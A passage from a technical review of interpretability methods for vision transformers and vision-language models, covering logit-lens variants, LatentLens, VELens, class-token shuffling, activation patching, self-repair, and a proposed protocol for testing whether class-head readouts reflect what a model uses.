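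Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the MLP between them. The other six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. To judge each readout, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the top five words and the image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and asked whether at least one word fitted. A word counted if it named something visible in the box, related more abstractly to what was there, or described something elsewhere in the image.

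Across all models and layers, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when they were compared with the language model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers, but in those based on the language model OLMo it reached 60% to 80% at layers 24 and 30. LatentLens averaged only 33% to 35% for two of the larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, although the paper's abstract claims that a majority of visual tokens are interpretable in every model and layer.

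Krojer and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with people's in 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. If GPT-5 and the people each accepted half of the tokens, a kappa of 0.68 would mean they agreed in 84% of cases.

Even a reliable judge may favour LatentLens, because its stored words all come from photo captions. Even a random selection of them would contain many words like "man", "tree" and "wall", which fit a lot of images. The logit lens chooses from the whole vocabulary, including punctuation, word fragments and words in other languages. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may influence the judgements. Giving the judge words that LatentLens returned for a different image would show how much of the 68% comes from this advantage.

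Even so, LatentLens offers a good explanation for the poor early readouts. Visual tokens in early layers tend to be most similar to text states from middle layers. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 for visual tokens at every depth. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. A visual token seems to enter the language model in roughly the form a word has after several layers. The input embeddings represent words before that processing, and the output matrix suits states near the end, so a visual token can carry content even when readouts based on either are unreadable.

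In images that contain written text, LatentLens returned the written word, while the logit lens often returned a plausible next word. For a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato". A map of logit-lens words can therefore mix descriptions of patches with predictions of the next word.

A token that the judge can interpret may still be of little use to the model. Purpose-built models with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, had tokens about as interpretable as those of models with CLIP or SigLIP. But the DINOv2 models' captions scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for the others. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the content that LatentLens finds affects the model's behaviour.

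### Function words in the late layers

In some models, the logit lens returns unhelpful words even in late layers. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that image patches in layers 26 to 28 mostly decoded to punctuation and words like "a", "in" and "by". They attribute this to *over-alignment*, in which training pushes visual tokens so close to text that general statistical patterns of language hide the visual details.

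To isolate these patterns, Saini and colleagues computed the *principal components* of the vectors of caption words, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The top components were nearly the same for several text datasets. They then removed these top components from the visual tokens, and the tokens decoded to words such as "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator".

A component common to all visual tokens can hide the more informative part specific to one patch. Suppose the patch-specific part adds 6 to the logit of "bench" and 2 to that of "a", while the common component adds 7 to "a". The top word is then "a", with 9, although the patch-specific part alone would rank "bench" first. Removing the common component corrects the readout in much the same way as the tuned lens's constant does.

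The examples cover only eleven patches from four images, and the function words have another plausible explanation. If late layers turn a visual token into a prediction of the next word, "in" or a comma could sensibly follow "bench". Removing the text directions may therefore change the readout from the next word to the token's current content, which would not show that language had overwritten anything.

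Saini and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, and the probes did better at every depth after the removal. Removing a direction can't add information, but it can help a probe with a penalty on large weights, like theirs, by making the remaining information easier to extract. The removal also reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object, from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA 1.5, although LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

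### Training patches to decode to the right word

Researchers can also train the model to give better readouts. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, add a *logit lens loss* during fine-tuning. Given a word $w$, such as "cat", and a box around the cat, let $P$ be the visual tokens that overlap the box and $Q$ all the others. If $p_i(w)$ is the probability that the lens gives the word at visual token $i$ in the last layer, the loss is

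$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p_i(w)\;-\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\log\big(1-p_i(w)\big)$$

The first part raises the probability of "cat" inside the box, and the second lowers it elsewhere. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add this loss, weighted by 0.5, to the ordinary loss for predicting text. They report sharper maps, fewer hallucinations and better localisation in LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with no loss of accuracy in answering questions about images.

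The stated motivation for the method is that visual tokens lose their local content as attention mixes them with text. This can't happen directly in a model that puts the image first and uses a causal mask, because visual tokens never attend to the text after them. Text tokens can copy information from visual tokens without removing it. Poor maps in such models must have another cause, such as the lack of any training signal for visual tokens in the last layer.

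Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the new maps as more faithful, meaning that the words match the right regions of the image. The words may not match what the model uses, however, because the loss applies to the last-layer states of image tokens, which can't affect the answer. In principle, fine-tuning could satisfy the loss by changing only the last block, so that every patch on the cat decoded to "cat" while the answers depended on the same information as before.

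In practice, the training signal also reaches earlier layers, where visual tokens do affect the answer, and the better results on hallucination suggest that something useful changes there. But the boxes also give the model extra information about where objects are, which could improve its answers whether or not it uses the directions that the lens displays. The results therefore show that the training makes readouts more legible, but not that it makes them more faithful. A direct test would remove the "cat" direction from middle-layer patches before and after the training. If the readout had become more faithful, the removal should affect the model's answers more after training.

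The training also makes a good readout weaker evidence. When an ordinary model's patch decodes to "cat", the model has formed that connection without being directly trained to, but after this training the same readout may only show that the loss worked. The loss also trains some patches toward the wrong label, because a box around a cat usually includes patches of floor or sofa in its corners.

It may also reduce detail. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that the loss doesn't suppress related words such as "kitten". But according to their gradient formula, raising the probability of "cat" also pushes the state away from every other word, in proportion to that word's current probability. Words with vectors similar to that of "cat" may still become more probable, but a patch that previously decoded to something as specific as "diam" could lose that detail.

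### Errors despite available information

When a model labels a red traffic light as green, it may have failed to encode the colour, or it may have encoded it but not used it. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 6,074 photographs and asked about the colour, material or shape of an object, with a fixed list of possible answers.

Their method, VELens, uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary but compares only the candidate answers. At each visual token inside a box around the object, it calculates the share of alternative answers that rank below the correct one. Suppose the correct answer, "yellow", ranks 400th, while "green" ranks 150th, "red" 900th and "blue" 2,500th. Two of the three alternatives rank below "yellow", so the score is 2/3. Only the order of these four words matters, so the score would be the same if hundreds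 of punctuation marks and function words ranked above them all.

The method combines the scores within the box into one number per layer. A simple classifier, trained on the dataset's labels, uses these numbers to predict whether the visual tokens contain evidence for an answer. For colours, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random true answer above a random false one) was 0.97 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen. Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence measure, restricted to the same box, reached 0.79 and 0.78. The difference may come partly from using every layer instead of a single maximum. Still, the results show that the same output matrix can recover much more from the visual tokens than is visible in the most probable words.

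An attribute alone isn't enough to answer the question, so Veikherman and colleagues also tested for evidence of the object itself. Their best combination used VELens for the attribute and attention to the box for the object, and reached a joint AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA and 0.91 in Qwen. They counted an error as a failure to use the evidence if the tests found evidence for both, as they did for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

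The classifier can find evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated lower limits. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the model encoded enough information, and $n$ the share in which the tests found no evidence. If the tests correctly find nothing in a fraction $q$ of the errors that truly lack evidence, then $n$ is at least $q(1-\mu)$, so

$$\mu\;\ge\;1-\frac{n}{q}$$

To estimate $q$, they added noise to the object in each image and counted how often the tests then found no evidence. This gave lower limits of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, which correspond to $q$ values of about 69% and 77%.

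The limits assume that the tests recognise naturally missing evidence at least as well as they recognise missing evidence in the noisy images. This could be wrong if, for example, the box also contains part of another object with the right colour. The tests may then find evidence for "red" although the model never encoded the traffic light's colour. Noise over the box would hide that cue, so $q$ would look higher than it is for real errors. The conclusion that most errors are failures of use is fairly safe for LLaVA, where it holds as long as $q$ is above about 31%. For Qwen, $q$ has to be above 60%.

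Evidence for the right answer may also be weaker than it seems. VELens judges each candidate answer separately, so it could find evidence for both "red" and "green" in the same traffic light. Applying it to the model's wrong answers would show how often this happens. If it found evidence for them nearly as often as for the right answers, many of these errors would reflect ambiguous information rather than clear information that the model didn't use. VELens is also given the object's location, whereas the model has to find the object in a scene that typically contains more than 17 objects.

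The estimate may not extend to unusual objects either. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, studied objects such as bollards, which LLaVA tends to call traffic lights. They kept the model frozen, added information about rare classes to its visual tokens and listed likely objects in the prompt. The model's answers improved, which suggests that its original visual tokens may have lacked some necessary information, though the prompt hints also contributed.

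Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by increasing the attention from text tokens to the object's visual tokens in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had found evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, because extra attention should help more when the tokens contain the answer. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. Either the intervention is too crude to use the information, or much of what VELens detects isn't in a form that the later layers can use.

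## Tests of whether the model uses what the readout shows

If the class head labels a patch "goldfinch", a researcher could make three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, *prediction*, is that the model tends to answer "goldfinch" when its patches decode to "goldfinch". The second, *dependence*, is that the answer depends on the directions that produced the label, so erasing them would change the answer. The strongest, *control*, is that replacing the patch's "goldfinch" content with "lemon" content would move the answer towards "lemon".

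Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that observation alone can support only claims about association, such as prediction, and that claims about dependence or control require interventions. In their example of a language model that refuses harmful requests, a state at one layer that predicts refusal may cause it, or an earlier layer may encode something that affects both. Similarly, a bird's outline in an early layer could produce both a patch's "goldfinch" label and the correct answer, without the label contributing to the answer.

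| Claim | Evidence from language models | Evidence for class-head readouts in vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Readouts approach the model's final output | Readouts improve with depth, though most studies compare them with the correct label instead of the model's output |
| Dependence | Causal basis extraction found that the tuned lens and the model rely on many of the same directions | Only indirect, from removing whole patches or class tokens |
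| Control | Swapping "spider" for "ant" along J-lens directions changed the answer | Apparently none |

Vilas and colleagues left model editing to future work, and later users of the method have mostly done the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* found higher readouts for the correct class in the middle-to-late layers, but left open whether those layers contain the mechanism behind the improved accuracy.

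The difference between what the readout shows and what the model uses matters most for patches. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), applying the output matrix to a state measures the state's direct effect on the output and misses any effect through later layers. In a class-token model, patches have no direct effect because the head never reads them. A patch's readout therefore shows what the patch would contribute if the head did read it, but the patch actually affects the output only through later layers.

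### Removing patches in order of importance

Vilas and colleagues tested one use of the class head by removing patches from ViT-B/32. They first gave each patch an importance score:

1. Apply the class head to the class token after a block, and compute the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class (minus the logarithm of that class's probability).
2. For each attention head in the block, compute how quickly this loss would fall if the class token paid slightly more attention to the patch. This is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight.
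3. Add up the results over all heads and blocks.

A short derivation shows what the score measures. Let $a_i$ be the class token's attention weight on patch $i$ in one head, and let $v_i$ be the vector that the head would add to the class token if that weight were 1. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of class $k$ in the class token's readout. Leaving out normalisation and the block's MLP layer, the score for chosen class $c$ is

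$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}=\Big(E_c-\sum_k \pi_k E_k\Big)\cdot v_i$$

The score is high if $v_i$ would raise the logit of class $c$ more than it would raise the other classes' logits on average, with more probable classes weighted more heavily.

This score applies the class head to $v_i$, which has already passed through the attention head's matrices, rather than to the patch's state $x_i$. A patch can therefore score well even if its own readout is nonsense, as long as the attention head converts its content into directions the class head can read. The attention weight $a_i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a patch that gets almost no attention from the class token can also score well. Once the readout gives class $c$ nearly all the probability, the bracket is close to zero, so blocks where the class token's readout is still spread across classes tend to count for more.

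Vilas and colleagues then removed patches gradually, measured the model's accuracy after each removal and computed the area under the accuracy curve. A good score gives a large area when the patches it ranks least important are removed first, and a small area when those it ranks most important are removed first. For comparison, they repeated the test with an established explanation method by Chefer and colleagues.

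| Patches removed first | Gradient score | Chefer and colleagues' method | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important | 83.63% | 84.54% | Higher |
| Most important | 41.28% | 39.29% | Lower |

The established method did slightly better in both tests, by 0.91 and 1.99 percentage points, but Vilas and colleagues consider the results similar. Both removal orders differed significantly from removing patches at random. Accuracy held steady or improved when they removed up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important.

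The improvement may come partly from using the correct label to compute the scores. Vilas and colleagues use the same symbol for the chosen class and the image's correct class, which suggests that they did this. Patches with evidence for a wrong class would then get low scores and be removed first, which can correct some of the model's mistakes. This could explain why the area, if it is the average accuracy over all the steps, is 83.63%, higher than the intact model's 81.71%. Repeating the test with the class the model predicts would show how well the score explains the model's decisions.

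The experiment intervenes on the model and shows that the gradient score finds patches the model needs. But it doesn't test the raw patch readout, because the score never uses the label that the class head gives a patch. Removing a patch also removes its colours, edges and other information, so we can't attribute the loss of accuracy to its class content.

### What the comparison with probes supports

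The claimed advantage over linear probes is based on the same removal test. Vilas and colleagues ranked patches by decoding score for the probes but by the gradient for their own method.

Decoding scores would probably do badly on this test with any classifier. A patch of sky that has picked up "goldfinch" through attention may decode perfectly in a late layer, but removing it from the input has little effect on the model's output, because the information came from the patches showing the bird. A patch showing the bird's wing might decode less well and still be essential to the patches that attend to it.

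Two more rankings would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the score type, gradient or decoding. One would rank patches by how well the class head decodes them. The other would compute the gradient from a probe on the class token instead of the class head. If the gradient rankings did well with both classifiers and the decoding rankings did badly with both, the advantage would come from the gradient.

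The existing result supports the narrower conclusion that how well a probe can decode a patch is a poor guide to the patch's importance. Maps of patch labels show how well the class head can decode each patch, and that may be a poor guide too.

### Shuffling class tokens between images

In January 2026, *Lab Note* reported a more direct test of the class token. The experiment ran images through five vision transformers in random batches of 128 and shuffled the class tokens within each batch at a chosen layer. Each image kept its own patches but usually got another image's class token. A random shuffle leaves an average of one of the 128 tokens in place, so it removes almost all of the link between the class token and the image.

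In all five models, shuffling had little effect on accuracy until the last layers. The models can therefore do without the label information that probes find in the class token in earlier layers.

Some of these models could have stayed accurate because their classifiers also read other tokens. *Lab Note* checked this by switching off the second special token in Facebook's distilled model and the average of the patches in DINOv2. With only the class token left, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, so the shuffle was working. The same check was not possible for CLIP, because the classifier in this experiment read only the average of its patches. The CLIP result is therefore little evidence about the class token, which CLIP normally uses as its output.

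*Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the early information, but this is stronger than the evidence allows. The residual stream carries the early state to the class head, so that state contributes directly to the logits, though the contribution can be too small to change the answer. Suppose that halfway through the model, the class token has a "goldfinch" logit of 1, and later layers add 9. If the token is replaced at that point with one from another image that has 1 for "bagel" instead, the model ends with 9 for "goldfinch" and 1 for "bagel". The answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change even though the logits do.

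The same example shows why the final prediction stays readable even if the model could do without the early class token. The later layers add the evidence again, or for the first time, by attending to the patches. The class head reads the sum, and after the last block its readout is the model's actual output. But it becomes doubtful that the earlier readouts are steps towards that output. When an early "dog" is followed by a late "tabby cat", the class token may have collected new evidence that doesn't build on the old, rather than revised its earlier prediction.

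*Lab Note* proposes that the model mostly works by making its patches distinctive enough to separate the classes, whatever class token they are later paired with. This would fit Vilas and colleagues' finding that patches keep their class information when cut off from the class token.

The source is one researcher's lab note, which uses subsets of ImageNet and presents its results as plots without repeated runs. The results are more credible because they are consistent across five models trained in different ways, and the experiment is simple to repeat. A stronger version would record changes in the logits as well as accuracy.

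### Patching a model that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared decoding and intervention in the same model. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background, with one output class for each number from 1 to 10. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. The dataset had 100 images for each number, and the model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

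Their main example is a pair of images. One contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang patched states between the two images, one layer at a time, in six experiments:

| Inserted state | Change in the model's count | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| B, from the two-object image | 1 to 2 | Early |
| The empty patches at B's position, from the one-object image | 2 to 1 | Early |
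| A, from the two-object image | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| A, from the one-object image | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token, from the two-object image | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Class token, from the one-object image | 2 to 1 | Final |

The experiments with A are the most surprising, because A looks the same in both images. By the middle layers, A's patch must contain information about the rest of the image, and the model uses that information to count.

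Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. Probes on object patches were inaccurate in the middle layers, where A's state could change the answer. Their accuracy passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching the objects no longer affected the answer. Probes on the class token reached about 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only near the end, which agrees with the shuffling experiment.

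Tests on images with more objects suggest why a patch can affect the model's count even though a probe on it can't find the total. Each patch may hold only part of the evidence, which the model combines later. When Huang and Chang inserted the rectangle's state from a three-object image into an image containing only the rectangle, the model's count rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. Inserting it from a four-object image also gave 2, and adding the state of one square briefly gave 3. No combination of the rectangle and two squares gave 4. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

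The architecture explains part of the mismatch. Patches can't affect the output after the last block's attention layer, so their lack of effect is an experimental finding only in the layers just before it. The probes may also partly explain the poor decoding in the middle layers. Each probe had to learn ten classes in 768 dimensions from 750 examples, one object patch from each training image (75% of 1,000). That many examples were enough for the class token, but patches differ by position and may need more.

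The study used new probes and never applied the model's own class head to the middle layers. A logit lens might have recovered even less from the object patches, or it might have isolated the part of their content that the model uses. Counting also differs from recognising a bird, because no single patch can show that an image contains four shapes, whereas a patch of yellow feathers is evidence for "goldfinch" by itself. The gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses may therefore be smaller in ordinary classification.

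The results still show that the accuracy of a token's readout doesn't establish whether the model uses that token. *Encoded but Unused* similarly found that vision-language models had encoded evidence for the right answer in many cases where they gave a wrong one.

### Editing directions inside image models

Replacing a whole token can't show which part of it matters. To find that out, a researcher has to edit the token's state along the direction the readout uses. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 edit directions in image models, but they take those directions from probes or sparse autoencoders, and none appears to use the rows of a class head.

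Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained a linear probe on a ViT-B/16 to estimate how far away the surface in each patch was. Removing the probe's direction from the patches raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing any of ten random directions usually changed it very little. This looks like strong evidence for dependence, but simple algebra guarantees most of it. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is its constant, removing the component along $w$ gives

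$$w\cdot\big(x-(x\cdot w)\,w\big)+b=b$$

The probe now gives the same estimate for every patch, whether or not the model uses depth. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test concerns the probe and that a causal claim about classification would require measuring the class logits.

A second experiment by Sanghavi is more informative because later layers process the edit. It replaced only the depth component of one image's patches with that of another image, then applied the probes from later layers. After an edit at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After an edit at layer 1, only 12% remained at the next layer. An edit to one layer can therefore fade before it reaches the output, perhaps because later layers recompute depth from the rest of the state or because the same content moves to other directions.

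Other studies measure the model's behaviour. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) sets a learned feature to a chosen strength in every patch and measures the change in CLIP's class probabilities. In examples from *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding or subtracting a probe's direction changed the targeted concept in the model's description of a street, while most of the rest of the description stayed accurate.

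*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies a model that recognises individual animals by comparing image vectors, and edits those vectors along probe directions for properties such as sex. A large enough edit could change the model's answer just by pushing the vector somewhere meaningless, so the study discards any edited vector that is further from its nearest neighbour among the ordinary images than 99% of those images are from theirs.

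These experiments show that a direction inside an image model can influence its output, but not that the class head's rows are such directions in the middle layers. The same content may lie along different directions there.

### Damage from the edit itself and self-repair

An edit can also damage the model just by being large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this effect in several image classifiers, including DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer with 12 attention layers. They replaced each attention layer's output with its average and recorded the loss of accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. They then applied the same change with its entries shuffled, so that it had the same size but no longer matched what the layer had computed.

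In five of the 12 layers, the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 percentage points. The shuffled ablation did more damage in two layers, including the first, where it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small, which badly disrupts some networks. A single random control can therefore make a real effect look too small as well as too large. For this reason, Kousar and Zia also used a control that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries but keeps their sizes unchanged.

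The opposite problem is *self-repair*, in which later components make up for an ablation and hide the importance of what the researcher removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found it in many later heads across several families of language models, but its size varied greatly from one prompt to another.

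One cause of self-repair is the final normalisation. If removing a head makes the residual stream shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 grows to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. A vision transformer normalises its final state in the same way, so the same arithmetic applies to its class logits.

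Later layers can also change what they add. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found language models in which removing one attention layer made a later one contribute substantially more. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some components always counteract an earlier signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the later layer detects the loss and compensates for it.

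They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the original signal, with 1 as normal and 0 as the midpoint between a true and a false statement, a later component's contribution is approximately

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

For example, a component with $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-3$ contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is gone. It appears to compensate for the loss, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases checked, so its share seems to depend on the task and the model.

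No one appears to have measured self-repair in a plain vision transformer, though the Diffusion Steering Lens study suggested that it may occur in some attention heads. Kousar and Zia have stronger evidence from MambaVision, a family of classifiers that combines attention with another type of layer. Removing all six attention layers from the smallest model at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time. Shuffled changes of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 7.8 points.

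The same thing could happen to class content. Erasing the "goldfinch" direction from one patch at one block might change nothing because 20 other patches hold the same evidence, or because the next block restores it. A lack of effect would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

### A protocol for testing a readout

These results suggest a procedure for checking a class-head readout. The example is a ViT-B/32 with a class token, in which several patches decode to "goldfinch" at the end of block 8.

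The model's own answer and the correct label differ on exactly the images where an explanation is most useful, so a test should compare the readout with both. Applying the class head to the average patch state at the same block gives a baseline ranking that is the same for every image, so whatever it predicts correctly needs no information about the image. Pairing each readout with the answer for a different image gives the rate of chance agreement. Another useful measure is how often patches decode to a wrong class that the model scores as about equally plausible.

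A linear probe can provide a trained comparison for the class head. It is fitted to the same kind of states from other images, with the model's answers as targets. If the probe does much better than the class head, the intervention should test the probe's directions too. Another option is to adapt the Jacobian lens to patches by averaging the derivatives of the class token's final state with respect to a patch's state. This would measure the indirect effect that the ordinary readout leaves out.

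**Change the content.** Choose an alternative class, such as "lemon". Multiply the difference between the "goldfinch" and "lemon" rows of the class head by the final normalisation's scale $\gamma$, entry by entry, and subtract the mean of the result from each entry. Call this direction $d$, and change each selected patch state to

$$x'=x-2\,\frac{d\cdot x}{\lVert d\rVert^{2}}\,d$$

If $d\cdot x$ was 6, it is now −6, so a preference for "goldfinch" becomes an equally strong preference for "lemon", apart from the head's constant terms. The formula is a reflection, so it preserves the vector's length. Because the entries of $d$ add up to zero, it also preserves the mean and standard deviation that the normalisation uses. After blocks 9 to 12 run, the effect is measured as the change in the final "lemon" logit minus the "goldfinch" logit, which is more sensitive than accuracy. Replacing the 2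 with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 shows whether the output changes gradually with the size of the edit. A value of 1 removes the preference without reversing it, which tests whether the output depends on it.

The edit can be checked in two cases where the architecture determines the result. Editing the class token after block 12 must reverse the preference in the output, apart from the constant terms, and editing the patches after block 12 must have no effect. Controls for the real edit include changes of the same size along the difference between two unrelated classes, and several shuffled and sign-flipped versions of the edit. Edited states that lie unusually far from any normal state should be discarded.

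To test whether later layers repair an edit, researchers can edit one patch, then all the patches that decode to "goldfinch", then the same patches at several blocks. They can then compare what each later layer adds to the two logits with and without the edit. If the later layers' additions offset the edit, the model may use the content even though its answer stays the same.

**Patching the whole state.** If the answer still doesn't change, researchers can replace the selected patches' entire states with those from a photograph of a lemon. Huang and Chang used the open-source library ViT-Prisma for this kind of patching. For language models, *MicroLens* (2026) combines two lenses with a display where users can edit any state they read. If replacing the whole state changes the answer but the edit along $d$ doesn't, the model uses those patches, but probably not through the content that the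 class head displays.
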